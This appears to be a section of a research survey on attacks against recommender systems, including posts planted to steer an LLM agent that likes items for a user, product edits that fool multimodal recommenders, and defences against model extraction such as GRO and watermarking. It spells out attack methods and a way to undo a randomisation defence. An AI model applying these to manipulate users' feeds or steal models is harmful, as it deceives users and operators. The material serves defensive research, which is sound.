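### When matching the victim's model isn't best

Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, varied both the model that writes the attack and the victim's model. In their set-up, the recommender is an ordinary one that compares embeddings, and the language model acts for the user, reading a social media feed and liking posts. The recommender scores a post by

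similarity to the user's profile × (1 + average similarity to the last five liked posts).

The attacker knows the user's public biography and adds 200 posts, all at once, to a pool of 2,000 genuine ones. The planted posts form five groups, the first very similar to the biography and each later one a little less so. Once the agent likes posts from one group, the second factor, which is one plus the average similarity to liked posts, raises the scores of the next group. For example, a genuine post with a profile similarity of 0.80 and an average similarity of 0.70 to the liked posts scores 0.80 × 1.70 = 1.36. A planted post with similarities of 0.72 and 0.95 scores 0.72 × 1.95 = 1.40 and ranks higher, although it suits the user less.

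The attacker can steer the feed only so far this way. Let c be the profile similarity of the lowest-ranked genuine post in the candidate pool. Under simplifying assumptions, Xing and colleagues show that a planted post needs a profile similarity of at least c / (2 − c²). If c is 0.8, the minimum is about 0.59.

Six language models were tested as the user's agent, with 50 user profiles and 400 rounds each. Posts from the last group first filled half the feed after 179 to 247 rounds on average. Of the 200 planted posts, 48 to 68 entered the candidate pool even though their profile similarity alone was too low to qualify them.

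Posts written by GPT-5.4-nano produced the strongest attack whichever model the agent used, so writing posts with the agent's own model was not generally the best choice. The paper shows this comparison only in a plot and does not give the size of the advantage. The result fits the idea that GPT-4o did well in VirusCascade because it wrote better descriptions.

The like rates may explain why matching the agent's language model mattered little here. An agent running on GPT-5.4-nano liked 9% to 14% of the planted posts, depending on their style, and 12% of comparable genuine ones. The attack only needed the agent to like planted posts about as often as genuine ones, because the rest of its effect came from the recommender's formula. Matching the embedding model may be more important for this attack. Attacks designed with one embedding model generally still worked with another, though the results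 followed no consistent pattern. In VirusCascade, by contrast, the text has to survive repeated rewriting by the victim's own language model, so matching that model could matter more.

### The same content on two multimodal recommenders

A multimodal recommender uses product images as well as text. Guan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *C3H*, consider a seller who edits one product's text and image, never queries the recommender and uses no fake accounts. The recommender processes the new content immediately, so the attack doesn't require it to be retrained.

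Such recommenders compress each item before comparing it with others. C3H tries to predict which details will survive, using CLIP, a public model that measures how well a text and an image match. It takes phrases from the product's own text and gives each one two scores. The first is

1 − (1 − C)(1 − V),

where C is how central the phrase is to the text and V is how much attention CLIP pays to the matching parts of the image. A phrase with C = 0.3 and V = 0.5 scores 0.65, so prominence in either the text or the image is enough. The second score multiplies a weight for the phrase's position in the text by its similarity to the image, so it is high only if both support the phrase. C3H ranks the phrases on each score and picks the two with the best combined rank. It then moves them to the front of the text, deletes filler words, and crops or brightens the image to emphasize them. It adds no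 new words.

Guan and colleagues first attacked VIP5, a small recommender trained on each dataset. They then applied the same content to Qwen2-VL, a general-purpose model that they prompted to recommend items without training it for the task. The table shows the share of users with the target in their top 20. MicroLens is a dataset of short videos. Only some prompts included worked examples.

| Dataset | Examples in the prompt | C3H on VIP5 | C3H on Qwen2-VL | Best rival on Qwen2-VL |
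|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroLens | Yes | 0.273 | 0.054 | 0.099 |
| MicroLens | No | 0.274 | 0.117 | 0.033 |
| Beauty | Yes | 0.029 | 0.056 | 0.096 |
| Beauty | No | 0.062 | 0.101 | 0.047 |
| Sports | Yes | 0.028 | 0.113 | 0.030 |
| Sports | No | 0.106 | 0.187 | 0.040 |

C3H's effect on Qwen2-VL ranged from one-fifth to four times its effect on VIP5. C3H designs the content using CLIP, not VIP5, as the surrogate for both models, so this isn't transfer from one victim to the other. VIP5 is the easier test because it reads images through CLIP features. The effect on Qwen2-VL is more impressive because that model has its own image encoder.

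The results also depended on the prompt. On Qwen2-VL, C3H beat all 15 rival attacks when the prompt had no examples, but when the prompt included examples, it lost to several image attacks on MicroLens and Beauty. A seller who doesn't know the platform's prompt therefore can't know which attack will work best. For VIP5, the type of prompt made almost no difference on MicroLens but a large difference on Beauty and Sports.

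These gains are smaller than they seem. The target again competed with about 100 items, so a random order would give 0.20, and C3H exceeded that only on VIP5 with MicroLens. Guan and colleagues also chose targets that no tested user saw in the top 20 before the attack, so any disturbance could only raise their exposure. Even a baseline that manipulates interactions at random reached 0.173 on VIP5 with MicroLens, which is 63% of C3H's score. With only 6 to 14 targets per dataset and no error bars, the smaller differences could be due to the choice of items.

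### What the transfer measures show

None of these papers reports everything needed for the three transfer measures. The table gives the hit ratios for PUDA on Beauty, C3H on Qwen2-VL and VirusCascade with GPT-4o as the helper.

| Attack | Competing items | No attack | After the attack | Designed on the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUDA, top 50 | Apparently the whole catalogue (54,542) | 0.03% | 0.09% | Not reported |
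| C3H, top 20 | About 100 | 0% | 5% to 19% | Not reported |
| VirusCascade, top 20 | About 100 | Not reported | 24% to 55% | Not reported |

PUDA's absolute gain is 0.06 percentage points, and its relative gain is 192%. C3H has an absolute gain but no relative one, because its baseline is zero. VirusCascade has neither. *The Like Trap* counts rounds and posts, so its results don't fit these measures. None of the four gives its share of the white-box gain, although researchers who own the victim model could have measured it.

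VirusCascade appears hundreds of times stronger than PUDA at least partly because it was tested under easier conditions. It was measured by top-20 places among 100 items, which are far easier to reach than the top-50 places among 54,542 items used for PUDA. Its attacker also controlled more accounts, equal to 5% of the number of real users, compared with 2% for PUDA.

### Defences against edited text

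Filters that look for unusual content had almost no effect on C3H. Guan and colleagues tested three such filters on MicroLens, each set to reject 5% to 10% of genuine items, and the target's exposure on VIP5 changed by less than 0.004. The attack only rearranges a product's own words and makes ordinary edits to its photo, so the result looks like any other listing. At the same setting, a shop with Beauty's 54,542 products would reject about 2,700 to 5,500 genuine ones.

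Human reviewers could barely distinguish VirusCascade's product descriptions from the originals. Twenty people each judged 120 descriptions and flagged 21.9% of VirusCascade's as manipulated, compared with 19.3% of the originals.

Defences that examine what the system stores or retrieves look more promising. On the CDs data, VirusCascade averaged 0.46 with no defence. This fell to 0.32 with Fraudar, which looks for suspicious patterns of interactions, and to 0.22 with ONION, which removes out-of-place words. A-MemGuard, which protects agents' memories, also reduced it to about 0.22. TrustRAG, which filters retrieved information, reduced it most, to 0.14. Hao and colleagues caution against comparing results across defences because each one changes how the recommender works. They don't report the target's exposure without an attack in these tests, so it's unclear how much of the remaining 0.14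 the attack caused.

The attacks above suggest that a thorough test of a defence for these recommenders needs at least two opponents: a seller who only rearranges true information, as in C3H, and a group of fake users who spread a claim through ordinary interactions, as in VirusCascade. A detector that looks for typing errors and odd punctuation could do well against older text attacks but miss both of these. The test should also count how many honest sellers the defence flags, since they also rewrite their titles to resemble those of popular products.

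## Limiting what queries reveal

A surrogate learns from the victim's recommendation lists, so an operator can try to make those lists less useful to copy. The mildest measures are returning fewer items and limiting how many lists an account can request. Stronger measures put wrong items in the lists or retrain the recommender to mislead anyone who copies it. A watermark is meant to prove copying afterwards. All of these measures also affect ordinary users, because the operator usually can't tell their requests from an attacker's.

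### Shorter lists

In extraction papers, the attacker can often see the victim's top 100 recommendations. In the LLM4MEA experiments, Zhao and colleagues varied the list length from 10 to 200 items for the NARM model on the Beauty dataset. Longer lists made the surrogate more accurate and more similar to the victim. They suggest shortening the lists, since users rarely browse that far. This would inconvenience the few users who do, and an operator can count them from its own logs.

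A limit on the number of recommended items has to cover everything a visitor can load. If a page shows ten items and adds ten more with each scroll, an attacker can still collect 100.

Zhu and colleagues also found that agreement tended to rise as lists grew from 10 to 100 items on MovieLens-1M. This is weaker evidence because they computed agreement over the whole list, and longer lists overlap more by chance. Two unrelated rankings of 3,416 films share, on average, about 0.3% of their top ten and 2.9% of their top 100.

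Neither experiment allowed the attacker extra queries to make up for shorter lists. Ten lists of ten items rank as many items as one list of 100, though they reveal less about any single history. A tester should therefore allow the attacker more queries when the lists are short.

### Rate limits

The earlier query counts suggest that a rate limit could slow extraction considerably. If each account could request 100 lists a day, the autoregressive method would need 2,500 days to collect its 250,000 lists on Beauty with one account, or 50 days with 50 accounts. Few ordinary users would notice such a limit, although it could affect people who share an account.

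*SAME Sample Reconstruction against Model Extraction Attacks* (2024) notes that detectors that keep a record of each user's queries are vulnerable to attackers who spread their queries over many accounts. An attacker's queries are also hard to recognize by their content. Zhang and Chen (2024), in *Defense Against Model Extraction Attacks on Recommender Systems*, point out that real behaviour is highly irregular, so an odd sequence of items may well come from a genuine customer.

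A query limit also gives less protection when attackers use better query methods. In the Sim4Rec experiments, Wang and colleagues used a SASRec surrogate to copy NARM on Beauty and reached an agreement of 0.374 with 2,000 histories, while the autoregressive method needed 5,000 to do about as well. Tighter limits can still have a large effect. When a NARM surrogate copied SASRec on the same data, Sim4Rec's agreement was only 0.192 with 1,000 histories and 0.109 with 500.

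A limit works best on services that recommend only from an account's recorded activity, where each invented history already costs the attacker real visits.

### Replacing some of the items

Zhao and colleagues also tested a defence that replaces a random 10% of each list with items drawn from the whole catalogue. The table shows the results for NARM on Beauty, where recall measures the surrogate's accuracy, not the victim's.

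| Query method | Agr@10, no defence | Agr@10, with defence | Recall@10, no defence | Recall@10, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.626 | 0.356 | 0.470 | 0.365 |
| Autoregressive | 0.321 | 0.323 | 0.364 | 0.360 |
| LLM4MEA | 0.639 | 0.448 | 0.467 | 0.397 |

Replacing a tenth of the items cut agreement by 43% for random queries and 30% for LLM4MEA, but did not reduce it for the autoregressive method. The replacements may have made that method's queries cover more of the catalogue, which could have offset the damage from the wrong labels. An autoregressive attacker picks each new item from the victim's list, so about one pick in ten would be a random product. Over 5,000 histories of 50 items, those picks and the random first items would cover about 42% of the Beauty catalogue, compared with 9% from the first items alone.

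Zhao and colleagues call the effect on recommendations slight, but they don't report the victim's accuracy with the defence. If the replacements are spread evenly across the list, an average of one of the top ten products would be chosen at random from 54,542, and the victim's hit ratio would drop by roughly a tenth. Many shops would consider that a large loss. An operator could leave the top ten alone and alter only the lower places, but the experiment doesn't show whether that would still protect the model.

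Zhu and colleagues used popular items instead, reasoning that people seldom dislike them. They replaced 5 to 25 of the 50 items in each list with random picks from the 100 most popular. They measured the victim's recall, which fell further as they replaced more items. Agreement between the surrogate and the victim also fell, even for attackers who never queried the victim and so couldn't have been misled by its answers. But they compared the surrogate with the altered lists, and if 25 of 50 items are random, even a perfect copy of the underlying model would match only a little over half the list. This is a simpler explanation for the drop in agreement than the one Zhu and colleagues give, which is that randomness makes the victim harder to imitate.

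*Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) tested defences for image classifiers that return only a label, and considered only defences that kept the classifier's loss of accuracy acceptable. In most cases, these defences reduced the performance of the attacker's copy by no more than 1%.

### Training the victim to mislead

Zhang and Chen's defence, gradient-based ranking optimization (GRO), changes the victim itself. During training, the operator runs a simulated attacker, called the student, and adjusts the victim so that its lists are hard for the student to learn from. The student has the victim's architecture and uses the pairwise loss described earlier.

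A list has no gradient because an item is either in a given place or not. GRO therefore writes the list as a "swap matrix", with one row for each place and one column for each item in the catalogue. An entry is 1 if that item is in that place and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the matrix by the student's scores puts those scores in the victim's order, so the student's loss becomes a function of the matrix entries and has a gradient with respect to each one.

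Suppose the catalogue contains only A, B and C. The victim returns the list A, B, and the student scores A, B and C at 2.0, 2.4 and 1.0. With a margin of 0.5, and leaving out the loss term that uses random items, the student's loss is 2.4 − 2.0 + 0.5 = 0.9.

1. The matrix has the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0).
2. The loss falls as the score in first place rises, so the gradients in the first row are (−2.0, −2.4, −1.0). The largest is C's.
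3. The loss rises with the score in second place, so the gradients in the second row are (2.0, 2.4, 1.0). The largest is B's.
4. The most misleading list is therefore C, B, which would raise the student's loss to 2.4 − 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.9.
5. A "swap loss" pushes the victim to score C above A.

The swap loss for a list of k places is

average of max(0, s(aᵢ) − s(bᵢ) + m),

where s is the victim's score, aᵢ is the item now in place i, bᵢ is the item the gradient favours there, and m is a margin. The victim trains on its ordinary loss plus λ times the swap loss, while the student keeps learning from the changing lists. The ordinary loss stops the victim from giving up too much accuracy. When training ends, the operator discards the student and deploys the victim.

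The example also shows that the swap loss is a fairly crude guide to which list would mislead an attacker most. Within a row, every gradient is the student's score for an item multiplied by the same number. The largest gradient therefore belongs to the item the student scores highest or the one it scores lowest, unless all the gradients in the row are zero. Across the rows with nonzero gradients, the gradient favours at most two different items, however long the list is.

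Zhang and Chen protected BERT4Rec with GRO on MovieLens-1M, MovieLens-20M and Steam, then attacked it with 3,000 autoregressive histories. They compared GRO with shuffling the top-100 list and with reversing it. On both MovieLens datasets, GRO preserved more of the victim's accuracy than either alternative and produced the least accurate surrogate. On Steam, the victim was slightly less accurate with GRO than with shuffling or reversing. But those two defenses left the surrogate about as accurate as the victim or better, while GRO made it much worse. GRO also worked against a NARM surrogate, even though GRO's student model was a BERT4Rec model.

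Shuffling and reversing are easy to beat on accuracy, because a reversed list puts the 100th item first. A list of ten items in the right order would be harder to beat, and it would not make the recommendations worse for most users. GRO also needs extra training and a different λ for each dataset. The best values ranged from 0.001 to 1.0 with no clear pattern.

The bigger limitation is that Zhang and Chen measured the surrogate's accuracy, not its agreement with the victim. An attacker wants to predict what the deployed victim will recommend, including any odd recommendations caused by GRO. A surrogate that reproduced those recommendations would look inaccurate in these experiments but would still be a good basis for an attack.

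### Marking the lists to prove copying

A watermark is a hidden pattern that the owner can later look for in a suspected copy. Zhang and Long (2024), in *Watermarking Recommender Systems*, train the victim model to memorize an unlikely sequence of items. The owner gives the suspect model the start of the sequence and checks whether it predicts the rest. They report that the mark survived distillation.

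Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Green-Red Watermarking for Recommender Systems*, got a different result when they extracted models marked in this way. In five of nine cases, the copy's top recommendation gave no evidence of the mark, and in the other four the confidence was about 25%. Their own method, GREW, spreads a weak signal over all the lists:

1. A secret key and the user's history determine which items count as "green". Items with similar embeddings tend to get the same colour.
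2. GREW considers only items that already score near the top, such as the best 50 or 100, so it doesn't promote products the user would dislike.
3. It adds a small bonus to the scores of the green items among them. The bonus is larger when the model is unsure which item should come first.

To test a suspect, the owner collects its lists, uses the key to colour the items again and counts the green ones. If an unmarked model would fill a share g of the places with green items, and the suspect fills a share p of N places, then

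Z = (p − g) / √(g(1 − g) / N).

With 1,000 lists of 20 items, g = 0.33 and p = 0.35, Z is about 6. Zhou and colleagues claim ownership when Z is above 4, which should happen by chance in about three of every 100,000 tests.

GREW makes an item green when the absolute value of a sine is below a threshold. The paper sets this threshold at 0.5 and gives the green share as 0.33. Both can be right, because the absolute value of a sine is below 0.5 for a third of all angles. The value of g should be the green share, since using the threshold instead would make Z badly wrong.

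Recommendations appear to get only slightly worse for users. Recall@10 for NARM on MovieLens-1M fell from 27.6% to 26.3%, the largest drop among the nine combinations of model and dataset, and on Beauty recall rose for two of the three models. For BERT4Rec on MovieLens-1M, however, Z ranges from 67 to 114 between experiments, and the recall in the main comparison matches the experiment with a Z of 67, so the stronger mark may reduce recall more.

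The table shows how well the mark survived extraction. The shares are for the top 20 on MovieLens-1M.

| Victim | Green share, unmarked | Green share, marked | Z, marked victim | Z, extracted copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT4Rec | 29.9% | 45.0% | 114 | 5.1 |
| SASRec | 33.9% | 58.7% | 182 | 6.5 |

Both copies pass the threshold of 4, and Zhou and colleagues call them undeniably traceable. The evidence is much weaker than that. If the tests covered the same number of lists, the copies' green shares were less than one percentage point above the baseline, compared with 15 and 25 points for the marked victims. Unmarked models vary by about as much. The unmarked SASRec has a Z of about 6.9 if g is 0.33, so the test as written would accuse a model that never had the mark. (The Z values for the marked victims avoid this problem by using each model's own unmarked share as g, which an owner wouldn't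 know for a stranger's model.)

The formula overstates the significance of the result because it treats every place in every list as an independent draw. Similar items share a colour and tend to appear together, so the green share varies more than the formula assumes. An owner could repeat the test with 1,000 other random keys. If the real key gives a higher green share than all of them, the odds of that by chance are about one in 1,000, and this estimate doesn't assume independent draws. The owner would need to have registered the key beforehand, since anyone could search for a key that happens to fit.

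The mark was also weaker near the top of the list. In a test where the victim and surrogate had different architectures, confidence was 95.9% for the top item and 99.94% for the top ten. Both were below the threshold, which only the top 20 passed. A thief who showed ten items per user might therefore escape detection in a test of that size.

GREW also made extraction less faithful. Agr@10 fell from 0.498 to 0.419 for BERT4Rec and from 0.424 to 0.326 for SASRec, although SASRec's Agr@1 rose slightly. Zhou and colleagues present the reduced fidelity as a second line of defence.

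A watermark is a weak defence against poisoning or profile pollution because the attacker never needs to show the surrogate to anyone. The owner can check a rival's public service for the watermark, but not a model on an attacker's own computer.

### Attackers who know about the defence

The table lists what the experiments on recommenders measured.

| Defence | Victim's accuracy | Attacker who knows of it | Later attack on the victim |
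|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter lists (Zhao and colleagues) | No | No | No |
| Random items (Zhao and colleagues) | No | No | No |
| Popular items (Zhu and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |
| GRO (Zhang and Chen) | Yes | No | No |
| GREW (Zhou and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |

An attacker who knows about the random replacement could probably undo most of it. If the operator draws new random items for every request, the attacker can submit each history three times and keep the items that appear in at least two of the lists. A genuine item is kept with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972, while a random one almost never appears twice. This requires three times as many queries.

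*ADAGE* (2025) tested a defence for graph neural networks against this kind of attacker and found that it still prevented model stealing when the attacker repeated each query up to 200 times. It also proposes giving identical queries identical noise, so that repeating them is useless. This might not be enough for a recommender, because the attacker could compare near-identical histories. Removing the oldest item from a history of 50 barely changes the genuine list but would produce new random items.

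Repeating queries wouldn't help against GRO, whose lists don't change from one request to the next. But GRO trains its student model with one particular loss, and an attacker could use another, such as the listwise loss from Sim4Rec. *Model Privacy* (2025) gives defences of this kind some theoretical support. It finds that an owner can resist stealing while keeping service quality high. Its analysis of a known attacker covers simple learning methods, such as nearest neighbours and polynomial regression, and assumes that attackers and ordinary users send the same kinds of queries, but a recommender's operator can't rely on either assumption.

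Attackers can also hide invented histories among ordinary ones. *D-ADD* (2025), a defence for image models, passed a test for this kind of attack that would also suit recommenders. The test compares a copy trained on all the queries with one trained only on the ordinary ones. A defence passes if the extra queries improve the copy of an undefended model but worsen the copy of a defended one, because the attacker then has no reason to send them.

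### Does lower agreement weaken the attack?

Limiting what queries reveal probably helps, but it is unclear how much. Wang and colleagues ran two poisoning attacks using surrogates extracted in different ways, and found that surrogates that copied the victim more closely produced stronger attacks. But the poisoning attack by Yue and colleagues worked about as well from the surrogate as from the victim, so a defence that only made the surrogate worse might not have weakened the attack at all.

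Their pollution attacks on NARM fall between these results. Agreement was 41% lower on Beauty than on Steam, but the attack's strength relative to a white-box attack was only 16% lower. Other differences between the datasets also affect these figures, but they suggest that cutting LLM4MEA's agreement from 0.639 to 0.448 might not cut the damage by a similar proportion.

### Testing a defence

*GraphIP-Bench* (2026) compares extraction attacks and defences for graph neural networks using shared queries, budgets and datasets. A tester can do the same for a recommender:

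1. Measure the victim's accuracy with and without the defence, using the lists that users would receive and ranking the whole catalogue.
2. Extract surrogates from both versions with the same number of lists. Include random, autoregressive and mixed histories, since random replacement stopped some of these and not others.
3. Measure each surrogate's agreement with the deployed lists and, separately, with the ranking before any alteration.
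4. Explain the defence to the attacker, who may then repeat queries, change the loss or add ordinary histories. Count all the extra lists.
5. Run the same poisoning or pollution attack from every surrogate, along with random fake profiles or random added items and a white-box attack on the defended victim.
6. Compare the result with a shorter list that costs users no more accuracy.

For a watermark, the tester should also extract copies from unmarked victims and count how often the ownership test accuses them.

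The comparison with random profiles matters because a defence against extraction can't reduce what an attacker achieves without a surrogate. For example, a target item might reach 5% of users with random fake profiles, with or without the defence. With profiles designed on a surrogate, it might reach 11% without the defence and 8% with it. The defence halves the surrogate's contribution, from six percentage points to three, but the item still reaches almost three-quarters as many users as it would without the defence.
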